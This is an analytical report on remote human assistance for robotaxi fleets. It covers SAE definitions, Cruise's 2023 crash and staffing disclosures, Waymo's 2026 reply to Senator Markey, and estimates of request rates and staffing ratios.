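# Remote assistance staffing in robotaxi fleets

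## What remote assistance is and how a request is handled

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives, with nobody at the wheel. Companies run fleets of these cars within fixed service areas, where most driving is routine. Sometimes the software cannot confidently interpret what is ahead, such as a construction crew's temporary lane lines that run onto the shoulder, or an object in the lane that might be an empty bag or something solid. The car then sends a message to an operations centre, where a person looks at the camera pictures and sends back advice. The industry calls this remote assistance. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* (2018) reports that most large developers were testing or planning some form of remote human help in the year that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened for business.

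Remote assistance is useful because driving produces many kinds of unusual situation, each of them rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds and each turns up once in a million miles. A car then meets one of them every thousand miles on average. To solve one kind completely, engineers must collect examples, change the software and test that the change breaks nothing else, and this removes only 0.1% of the encounters. An adult who can drive will manage most of the thousand kinds on first sight. The same person can help one car now and another across town a minute later, so a small staff can cover a whole fleet, provided the cars do not all need help at once.

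The robotaxi developer Motional, in *Smart Choices*, describes 99 per cent of driving as routine, a figure best read loosely. Its examples of the rest are debris blowing across a road and a vehicle parked across the travel lanes. How long people will have to handle such cases is a matter of opinion. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, report that remote operation is commonly seen as a bridging technology. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, rules out removing people entirely this decade and probably the next. He sees the commercial problem as reducing the time they spend without reducing it too far.

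### The terms

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, provides the standard vocabulary. Engineers cite it as J3016. It defines the automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, changing speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

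J3016 ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over if something fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. At Level 4, the ADS handles those situations itself by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop on the shoulder or in its current lane, where it obstructs the traffic behind it.

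J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system (ADS) "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS still performs the entire driving task. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

Level 4 permits remote assistance because the levels depend on who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback, and a remote assistant performs neither. If nobody answers, the car can still stop safely, but it may need the assistant's help to continue the trip. According to an interview in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a vehicle that needs help to pass an obstacle is Level 3 if a person at the centre steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions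 that the vehicle carries out itself. J3016 is a little more lenient, since it allows a remote driver to bring a broken-down Level 4 delivery vehicle back to its yard once the vehicle has parked itself. A vehicle that relies on a person for the fallback does not qualify as Level 4.

SAE International states in J3016 that manufacturers assign driving automation levels according to their design intent, and that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. J3016 also recommends calling a system "cooperative rather than autonomous" if it depends on outside help for important functions, but the companies don't follow this advice in their marketing.

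Advising is harder to separate from driving than the definitions suggest. Planning a manoeuvre is part of the dynamic driving task, and an assistant who draws a path around a parked lorry has plainly done some planning. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal from the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, describes support for "tactical functions" while the ADS performs the entire driving task. Read literally, this is a contradiction under J3016, which counts tactical functions as part of the driving task. Shi and colleagues try to resolve it by asking how the ADS processes what the person sends. That seems the right question, since a path that the ADS can refuse or alter differs from a steering command, even if the person uses the same mouse to send both.

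The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under an SAE affiliate, wrote its own voluntary guidance to clear up the confusion. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) keeps J3016's definition and adds a process that covers which data the vehicle collects, which events ("triggers") prompt a request, and how the assistant responds. According to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, led the push for this guidance. The letter is one of seven in which companies answered questions from the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. According to Waymo's letter, TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme against the guidance in 2025. In August 2026 the consortium followed it with SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance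 Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train and assess the staff.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter to Markey contains a usable example. A car comes to a pick-up and drop-off zone where the traffic controls are unusual. The ADS detects that the scene does not fit, brings the car to a safe stop and sends a request. (The example describes a design. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven replies, mentions that Motional typically still had a person in the car to supervise.)

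Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help, but other companies set the threshold elsewhere. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara writes that the company's automated driving system (ADS) sends requests as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed, and that it keeps driving while it waits. It resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent has answered. Any comparison of request counts between companies would need to account for this difference.

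The vehicle sends a view of the scene with its request. Motional's assistants receive data from the exterior cameras and sensors, along with a proposed plan, but cannot see the cabin. Zoox's assistants, called TeleGuidance tacticians, receive what the vehicle's cameras and microphones pick up and the actions the ADS intends to take. Sending a plan saves time because approving one takes less work than devising one.

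The company then assigns the request to an assistant. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one. Waymo's software matches each request to an available agent certified for that type of request, and agents must pass a test for each type before they handle it live. If one of Waymo's operations centres goes down, another takes over its work. According to Zoox's letter, the company monitors in real time how busy its tacticians are across its centres. When they are too busy, it can call in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. The last option means that the supply of tacticians can limit the size of the service at that hour.

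The assistant looks at the car's situation and answers its request. At Waymo, the agent's tasks range from simple checks of whether the car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In the Motional example, the assistant may approve the plan on the screen or propose another, such as making two lane changes in a row to pass the congestion in the outer lane instead of waiting for it to clear. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* recounts the AVSC's construction example, in which the ADS has already worked out that the temporary lines lead onto the shoulder. Its programming normally forbids driving there, and the assistant confirms that it is acceptable in this case.

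The street may have changed in the seconds since the request, so the ADS checks the advice against the live scene before acting on it. Waymo published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Motional's rejects any path that mounts a kerb. When the advice passes the check, the car moves off and the assistant becomes available for another request.

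Every company assured Markey's office that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing for dangers the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist in the path, than for the question that prompted the request. In an example from J3016, a car stops for an object that a remote assistant then identifies as an empty bag. If the assistant were wrong, the ADS would have little basis for rejecting the answer, because it requested help when it could not identify the object itself.

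### When no answer comes

Aurora requires that a truck be no less safe if a specialist fails to respond, and Interiano describes pulling safely off the freeway as the expected manoeuvre. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a place to pull over. Motional's car stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send field staff if advice cannot solve the problem. Remote assistance exists in large part to avoid these trips.

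The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reads these arrangements as a concession that the cars depend on people, and points out that they assume a car can reach the roadside unaided. The cars do depend on people to finish the trip, but that does not show that a car is unsafe while it waits. The second point is stronger because, under J3016, a stop in the travel lane can count as a minimal risk condition, and none of the seven letters includes a count of such stops.

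Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help may be bad for economies of scale but are not a safety problem in themselves. He was worried about cars that don't ask for help when they should, because they are "driving confused without realizing it". The steps above don't protect against that, since they all begin with a request.

### Who else works behind the fleet

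Remote assistants are a small part of the staff. SAE International's 2023 best practice separates them from other staff by function, in a scheme that KPMG (2024) reproduces. Work for vehicles consists of driving, monitoring, dispatching and ADS assistance. Work for humans consists of customer support, dealing with the authorities and supporting other road users. Only ADS assistance is remote assistance in the strict sense.

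Companies do not separate these roles as clearly as the AVSC's scheme does. Waymo has an Event Response Team in the United States that responds to collisions, talks to police and riders, gathers data for regulators and arranges towing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes this team in its count of about 70 remote assistants on duty, although none of these tasks involves answering a question from the ADS. Tesla's assistants also speak with riders who ask for help. Zoox maintains that its tacticians are not involved until a request arrives, but it told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that they "will monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". The AVSC's scheme treats such monitoring as a separate and more demanding job. French official guidance, DGITM (2024), groups passenger assistance, contact with first responders and monitoring of the vehicle's condition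 as remote intervention.

Field crews recover stranded vehicles, and depot staff repair, clean and prepare vehicles for passengers. None of these workers provide remote assistance, and published headcounts of assistants seldom include them, but a request that goes unanswered can create work for them.

### Four quantities

The request rate is the number of requests per mile, trip or hour of driving, including requests that no person answers. Handling time is how long an assistant spends on one request, which is the time the employer pays for. Response time runs from the moment the car sends the request until the answer arrives, which is how long the passenger and any driver stuck behind the car have to wait. If a car waits fifteen seconds for a free assistant, who then needs ten seconds to look and reply, the handling time is ten seconds and the response time is twenty-five, plus a fraction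 of a second for the network.

Waymo says its average response time is "a matter of seconds" and grades its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and to resolve a request. It aims to help so quickly that passengers may not notice, but acknowledges that a hard case can keep the car waiting for a minute.

The staffing ratio is the number of vehicles per remote assistant on duty. The vehicle count may include all those the company owns or only those on the road at that hour. The number of assistants on duty is much smaller than the number employed. Aurora's specialists, for example, work twelve-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, which averages 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes four people, before allowing for holidays and lunch breaks. The ratio also means little without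 the request rate and the handling time, which together determine how much work each vehicle creates.

Companies guard the request rate most closely of these quantities. Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven declined to say. Waymo stated that its requests per mile had fallen materially but withheld the numbers as trade secrets. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. Because these are shares, they don't show how much the total changed. It would have fallen by almost nine tenths if all other kinds of request had stayed as frequent, but by less, or not at all, if those had become more frequent.

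## Cruise's disclosures in 2023

In November 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise, 80% owned by General Motors (GM), disclosed how often its cars requested remote assistance and how many people it kept on duty to respond. It did so after a serious crash, the loss of its permit and a newspaper investigation. When Senator Markey's office asked for this information in 2026, all seven companies declined to provide it.

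Cruise opened its driverless rides in San Francisco to the public in February 2022 and began charging for them that June, ahead of Waymo. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) describes the control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where hourly staff worked around the clock in cubicles with three screens each. These remote assistants suggested routes to stuck cars. They also watched Cruise's human test drivers and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink too slowly.

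### The crash and the suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigators' reports. The automated driving system mistook the crash for a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to reach a minimal risk condition at the kerb, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. It came to rest after 8.8 seconds.

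Five seconds was too slow here because the car did not wait for a response, though it would be a good response time for a car waiting behind a parked lorry. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before it moved again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, claiming that the company had shown it a video without the dragging. Cruise (2024) later filed its lawyers' investigation with the state's utilities commission. The lawyers found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video to officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it in three of the meetings. They also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging to the regulators, though employees said they had discussed it fully with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. After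 the suspension, Cruise took all its cars off the road nationwide, nearly 1,000 vehicles according to Michigan Public (2023).

### What each figure counts

*Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) quotes an early November New York Times report that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operations told the newspaper that workers "intervened to assist" the cars every 2.5 to five miles.

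Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* reproduces most of what he wrote. Vogt said Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments. He said the Times's mileage figure counted how often a car opened a remote assistance session, which this report calls a request. According to Vogt, cars often sent requests before it was certain they would need help, and resolved many of them before a person looked. Many others were only for confirmation that the car could proceed, which took seconds.

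Cruise then answered questions from CNBC. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a spokesperson said that requests came every four to five miles, repeated the 2–4% figure, and said that there was typically one remote assistant for every 15–20 driverless cars. New assistants trained for two weeks before they started.

The figure of four to five miles lies within the Times's range, although Teslarati treats it as a correction. The two sources agree reasonably well on the interval but disagree about whether a person helped each time or the car only requested help. If Vogt was right, a person helped less often than every four to five miles, but how much less often depends on what he meant by "many". If the cars had resolved half of their requests alone, a person would have helped every eight to ten miles.

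Remote assistants were only a small part of the 1.5 workers per vehicle. Mathews mentions customer service, incident management and roadside dispatch in the same Scottsdale office, and Koopman mentions crews in San Francisco who recovered disabled cars. The assistants worked four ten-hour days a week, so staffing one position around the clock took at least 4.2 of them. At one assistant on duty per 15–20 cars, Cruise would have needed to employ 0.21–0.28 assistants per car, or 14–19% of the 1.5. This assumes that the Times counted employees rather than people on shift, and that the cars ran day and night. If either assumption is wrong, the assistants' share was smaller.

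The ratio also depends on which vehicles are counted. If Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each of the 400 cars, it had 600 workers in total. Cruise grounded nearly 1,000 vehicles, including cars with human drivers, and 600 workers would be about 0.6 per vehicle for that larger group.

Later accounts often changed what the numbers measured. Michigan Public reported that remote workers had to intervene "to control" the cars every 2.5 to five miles, although Cruise maintained that its assistants gave route advice and did not control the cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that human operators were intervening in almost 5% of rides, but Cruise's figure was a share of driving time, and treating it as a share of rides understates how many rides involved assistance. DSHR's Blog guesses that an average ride was five miles long. A ride of that length would average about one request, and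 if requests fell at random, roughly two in three rides would have at least one.

In September 2022, Vogt said in a Reuters article carried by Carrier Management (2022) that Cruise's cars in San Francisco relied on humans less than 1% of the time. Fourteen months later, he gave a figure at least twice as high. The work may have become harder, as Cruise (2022) had asked the utilities commission in December 2022 to let its passenger service run at all hours and at up to 35 mph. Alternatively, the earlier figure may have counted only the time when a person was helping, while the later one counted the whole session. Both figures came from Cruise, which published the second while regulators were accusing it of withholding information.

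### Working through the numbers

The table applies Cruise's staffing ratio to both ends of Vogt's range to check the company's figures against one another. The last two rows also use an assumed average speed of 10–12 mph for city driving, including traffic lights and passenger stops. At that speed, a request every four to five miles means two to three requests an hour.

| | Assisted 2% of the time | Assisted 4% of the time |
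| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars that one fully busy assistant could cover | 50 | 25 |
| Utilisation with 15 cars per assistant | 30% | 60% |
| Utilisation with 20 cars per assistant | 40% | 80% |
| Assistance per car in each hour of driving | 72 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Time per request, at two an hour | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Time per request, at three an hour | 24 seconds | 48 seconds |

The results are plausible, which is some evidence that the company's figures are consistent with each other. Assistants who were busy 30–80% of the time had spare time for moments when several cars needed help at once, and in Scottsdale they also had to watch the test drivers. An average of 24–72 seconds per request fits Vogt's description of many quick confirmations and a few long sessions. At a higher average speed of 15 mph, the average request would take 19–48 seconds.

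Those seconds only approximate handling time. The spokesperson said that assistance was "in session" 2–4% of the time, and a session may have begun when the car sent its request, before an assistant looked at it. If so, assistants spent less time on each request than the table gives, and their utilisation was lower. The average also includes requests that the cars resolved alone. If half of the requests ended that way and took almost no time, the other half averaged 48–144 seconds each.

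The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise "employs" one assistant per 15–20 vehicles. This ratio almost certainly counts assistants on duty rather than everyone on the payroll. If it counted the payroll, then at 4.2 employees per seat, each assistant on duty would have covered 63–84 cars. With all those cars driving, they would have needed at least 76 minutes of help every hour from one assistant, even if each car needed help only 2% of the time.

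GM Authority (2024), citing Reuters, reports that Cruise's cars drove about two million driverless miles in California in 2023. At one request every four to five miles, the cars would have made 400,000–500,000 remote assistance requests between January and the suspension in late October, or an average of about one a minute around the clock.

### Vogt's cost argument

Vogt wrote that the 2–4% was "low enough already that there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", especially since having people review some situations was useful. When Reuters asked him in 2022 whether he could foresee removing human oversight altogether, he had replied "Why?" (Scott, 2022, *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*). He thought customers would like to know that a person was always there to help. California law also required a communication link between the car and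 a human operator, so Cruise could not have closed the control room even if its cars had no longer needed help.

If an hour of an assistant's time on duty cost Cruise $30, including taxes and benefits, remote assistance cost $1.50–$2.00 per vehicle-hour at one assistant per 15–20 cars. A driver in every car would have cost $30 per vehicle-hour at the same rate. Replacing drivers with shared assistants would therefore have already removed 93–95% of this labour cost, and software that never needed assistance could remove only the remaining 5–7%. A different hourly cost, such as $20 or $40, would change the dollar figures in proportion but leave the percentages the same.

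Remote assistance cost Cruise very little in 2023 compared with its other spending. If all 400 cars had driven day and night for a year, it would have cost $5–7 million. The Times reported that GM was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, so remote assistance would have been less than a third of 1% of the total. Halving the number of requests would have saved at most $3.5 million a year, and only if Cruise could also have halved the number of assistants, some of whom were there to handle busy periods.

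DSHR's Blog concludes the opposite, that the "remote drivers" would cost more than the drivers they replaced. It assigns each car 1.5 workers for an eight-hour day at $18 an hour, which comes to $216 a day, compared with $144 for one Uber driver. But most of those workers were not remote assistants, who account for $30–$40 of the $216 on the 14–19% estimate above. The remaining $176–$186 was still a serious problem for Cruise, but it was mostly for cleaning, charging and recovering cars.

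Vogt's argument is weaker for the company that Cruise planned to become. Cruise was aiming for $1 billion of revenue in 2025, which means about 95 million rides a year at the average San Francisco fare of $10.50. A five-mile ride takes 25–30 minutes at 10–12 mph, so it needs $0.63–$1.00 of remote assistance, not counting any time the car drives empty. The total is $60–95 million a year, and halving it would save enough to pay many engineers. Vogt did not account for the fact that further reduction becomes more worthwhile as the fleet grows.

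He had a better point about the usefulness of human review. Engineers can reduce requests for help by making the software more competent or by making it slower to send them. The second method saves seconds of labour but risks leaving a car to act alone when its software can't interpret the situation correctly, as happened on 2 October. Mathews reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8–12 million, which exceeds the estimated cost of a year's remote assistance for 400 cars under the assumptions above.

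The disclosures started an argument about autonomy as well as cost. Gary Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, suspected that the cars could not operate without remote assistants. Brad Templeton (2023), in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, argued that a few requests for help an hour raised no safety problem and did not hurt the business.

### The end of the service

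Cruise had little chance to improve on its figures. Vogt resigned on 20 November 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the company laid off about 900 people, 24% of its employees. With no cars to help, the remote assistants who remained in Scottsdale spent their shifts labelling video clips. GM replaced most of the management and cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion.

Cruise returned its cars to the road slowly. In an April blog post, Cruise (2024) announced that people would begin driving them again, and by June the company had cars driving themselves in Phoenix and Dallas under human supervision. In October 2024, some test cars in Houston had nobody behind the wheel. Their safety drivers had moved to the front passenger seat, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that they still had controls to stop the car at any time. GM gave up the robotaxi business that December. Fortune (2024)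 noted that Ford and Volkswagen had already backed away from their own billion-dollar investments.

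## Waymo in 2026 and its 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles

By February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis, roughly three times as many as Cruise took off the road in 2023. Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (May 2024) explains the company's remote assistance and compares it to phoning a friend, but gives no figures on staff or requests. Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer, such as which lane a construction crew means to close with oddly placed cones. The assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. In harder cases, the assistant requests a particular lane or proposes a path. For example, on a blocked, narrow street, a car can make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which its software normally avoids.

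Waymo wrote in that post that its cars resolved the "vast majority" of such situations without assistance. It used the same phrase in its 2026 letter to the Senate, so the wording doesn't show whether the cars had improved in between.

### The Senate investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) gives the deadline for their answers as 17 February. Of his 14 questions, 11 concerned how each company's remote assistance worked, and the other three covered incidents, training and internal policies. In question 1(c), he asked how often vehicles invoked a session, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan.

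The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars the next day. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, most of it concerned safety, competition with China and whether Congress should write national rules. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, stressed the "critical role of federal leadership." When Markey questioned him, he disclosed that some of Waymo's remote assistants worked in the Philippines.

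The disclosure also worried Republicans. Carter (2026), a congressman from Georgia, asked the transportation secretary to investigate what he called "remote vehicle operators" abroad. Markey had already warned in his letters that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

Waymo says its assistants have less power than that scenario assumes. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team can move a stopped car a short distance at 2 mph, and that the team has done so only in training. Intruders at a centre in the Philippines could still send wrong answers to many cars, and the automated driving system would not catch every wrong answer.

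### Who the 70 are

Waymo answered Markey on the day of the deadline and published the main figures in a blog post. It reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides each week. The letter lists one site in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. About half of the assistants are in the United States.

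The 70 are the assistants on shift, not the total employed, though Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo "employs only 70". The letter gives examples of nine-hour shifts, so three shifts cover a day. If each person works five shifts a week, Waymo needs 4.2 people to fill each position around the clock, the same ratio as Cruise, or nearly 300 people in total. Jalopnik reports that each Waymo depot has about 70 staff, so even 300 assistants would be a small part of the workforce.

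McNamara, who heads Waymo's operations, objected to Markey's comparison of the assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who stay responsible for a flight from start to finish. A Waymo assistant answers one request, typically within seconds, then returns to a shared pool until another car needs help. By McNamara's account, no assistant watches 43 cars at once, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the 70 as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis".

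New assistants attend lectures on the automated driving system, shadow experienced colleagues and practise on simulations built from recorded events. They then work under supervision on the live tools before taking their certification tests. Waymo retrains and recertifies everyone every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must take remedial training before returning to live work.

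Emergencies go to the US-based Event Response Team. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo car during the response to a shooting in Austin. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds and, with Waymo's staff talking to him, took nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, far longer than the few seconds McNamara calls typical for an exchange.

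Contractors run the Philippine operation under Waymo's supervision. Assistants there need a local driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this inadequate. It found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US licence. A US licence shows that someone once passed a test on American road rules. Waymo's certification tests are closer to the job, but outsiders can't see the pass marks or error rates, so they can't judge whether the tests are a good substitute. The distance adds only a tenth of a second to Waymo's median one-way network latency.

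Waymo can point to one outside check, an audit by TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site observing training and daily work. They examined whether the staff were giving advice or driving remotely, and concluded that the programme followed the AVSC's guidance. McNamara's summary of the audit does not cover how often cars send requests or whether 70 people are enough to answer them.

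### What the companies withheld

The seven companies withheld the frequency of requests in different ways. Tesla's reply skips question 1(c). Interiano told Markey only that the frequency "varies" at Aurora. Nuro warned that publishing details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities or reveal confidential information. May Mobility argued that its rate changes continually and that, without a standard measure, companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". The objection is fair because companies set different thresholds for a request, but May Mobility could have addressed it by publishing its definition with the number.

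McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses trip and mileage projections to plan its staffing. He says the company keeps the figures private because the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", since the cars resolve most of them alone, and because the figures are trade secrets whose release would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress".

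These reasons conflict, since a number that reveals engineering progress must have something to do with performance. Both can hold if the number by itself means little to an outsider but a rival with its own data could learn a lot from the trend and the breakdown by city. Even so, the first reason applies only to half of Markey's question. He also asked how often human input changed the driving plan, a figure that would exclude the requests Waymo considers immaterial. Waymo withheld that figure too, along with its answers on incidents and internal policies.

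Waymo also classed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, although 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles works out to about one for every 43. It may have meant the ratios it uses to plan each shift, which would be more informative than this overall figure.

Markey published his report on 31 March, unpersuaded by the companies' reasons. He accused them of "a stunning lack of transparency" and announced that he was working on legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In the report, he argued that the companies are hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy" and cited a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. In a more measured letter to NHTSA the same day, he requested an investigation but accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important redundancy (Markey, 2026).

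Markey is right that the public can't judge how much the cars depend on people without some measure of how often the cars request help. His reference to the level of autonomy is less precise, because a car that requests help every mile and one that requests it every thousand miles can both be Level 4.

Waymo's claim that requests per mile have fallen is plausible but hard to interpret without the figures over time. Better software would reduce requests per mile, but so would a higher threshold for sending a request or a larger share of easy miles. For example, if Waymo added freeway trips, where cars can drive for miles without meeting a double-parked van, the rate would fall even if the software on city streets were unchanged.

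Other missing data would help show how the requests affect people outside the car. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) complains that Waymo redacts parts of its reports to California's utilities commission. The public can't see where its cars stop away from the kerb or how long they stay there. Those records could show how long other traffic waits behind a stopped car, including when the car is waiting for an assistant. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has also pressed the state for more transparency.

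### From the staffing ratio to the request rate

Waymo's published figures work out to about 340 miles and 34 trips for each hour of an assistant's time. The fleet drives four million miles and provides 400,000 trips a week. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, that week includes 11,760 assistant-hours (70 × 168).

The next step is to ask how many requests an assistant handles in that hour. An assistant who is busy for half of it spends 1,800 seconds on requests, and can handle 60 of them at 30 seconds each. Since the fleet has driven 340 miles per assistant in the meantime, assistants handle one request every 5.7 miles. In general:

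miles per handled request = 340 × handling time in seconds ÷ (3,600 × utilisation)

Waymo has not published the average handling time or utilisation. The table gives the miles per handled request for a range of assumed values.

| Average handling time | Assistants busy 5% of the time | Busy 25% | Busy 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 19 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 seconds | 57 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 60 seconds | 113 | 23 | 11 |
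| 120 seconds | 227 | 45 | 23 |

Waymo's 70 assistants could be handling a request every six miles or every 113. At about ten miles driven per trip, that would be nearly two requests per trip or one every eleven trips. Across the fleet, it would be about 100,000 requests a day or 5,000. The ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 vehicles therefore doesn't show how often the cars need people, and it isn't proof of either independence or dependence.

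If assistants handled a request only once every 100 miles and spent ten seconds on it, each would be busy for 34 seconds an hour. Waymo would be paying 70 people to wait almost all the time, which seems odd for a company that grades them on handling time. If the exchanges really are that short, either requests are fairly frequent or the assistants have a great deal of spare time.

Waymo needs some spare assistant time for busy moments and in case a site fails. A few long cases could also account for much of the work. If one request in a hundred took 30 minutes and the others took ten seconds, the average would be 28 seconds, but Waymo could still truthfully say that a typical exchange takes seconds.

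Waymo's count of 70 includes its Event Response Team, but Waymo doesn't give the team's size. If 20 of the 70 were on that team and spent their shifts on collisions and towing, only 50 would handle requests from the cars. The fleet would then drive 476 miles per assistant-hour, and every distance in the table would be 40% longer. Assistants also log out for breaks, so fewer than 70 may be available at any moment, which would lengthen the distances further.

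The formula leaves out requests that the cars resolve before an assistant opens them. If nine in ten requests ended that way, one handled request every 5.7 miles would mean that a car sent one every 0.57 miles. At the other end of the range, one handled every 113 miles would mean one sent about every 11 miles. But a car may also resolve the problem while an assistant is studying the pictures, and the time the assistant has spent counts as handling time even though the answer goes unused.

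### Vehicles owned and vehicles driving

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 assistants gives about 43 vehicles per assistant. But some of those vehicles are charging, being cleaned or waiting in a car park for a passenger, and few of them will send a request. Waymo doesn't disclose its exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a car averages 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,590 cars are driving at once, or 23 per assistant. The average car would be on the road for nearly 13 hours a day, which is plausible for a taxi that also has to charge.

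If all 70 assistants were busy every second, they could help 70 of the 1,590 cars being driven, so a car could have an assistant's attention for at most 4.4% of its driving time. If the assistants were busy 50% of the time, the figure would be 2.2%, and at 5% it would be 0.2%. The upper limit depends on the assumed speed. At 10 mph, 2,380 cars would be driving and the limit would be 2.9%, while at 20 mph it would be 5.9%. These are weekly averages, and the figures for the Friday evening rush may be quite different from those for four in the morning.

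Cruise reported one assistant per 15–20 driverless cars in 2023. Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant suggests that its assistants cover two to three times as many. The wording of the Cruise spokesperson's answer suggests, but doesn't establish, that Cruise counted only cars on the road. If it did, the fairer comparison is with Waymo's ratio of 23, which is only modestly higher than Cruise's.

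Waymo's lead is clearer when measured in miles per assistant-hour. Its cars drove 340, compared with 150–240 for Cruise's at the 10–12 mph assumed earlier. Faster roads may explain part of this gap, since Waymo was using freeways and Cruise's figures came from dense city streets. But Waymo's staff count includes its emergency staff, while Cruise had separate incident managers, so Waymo's lead on ordinary requests may be larger than it looks.

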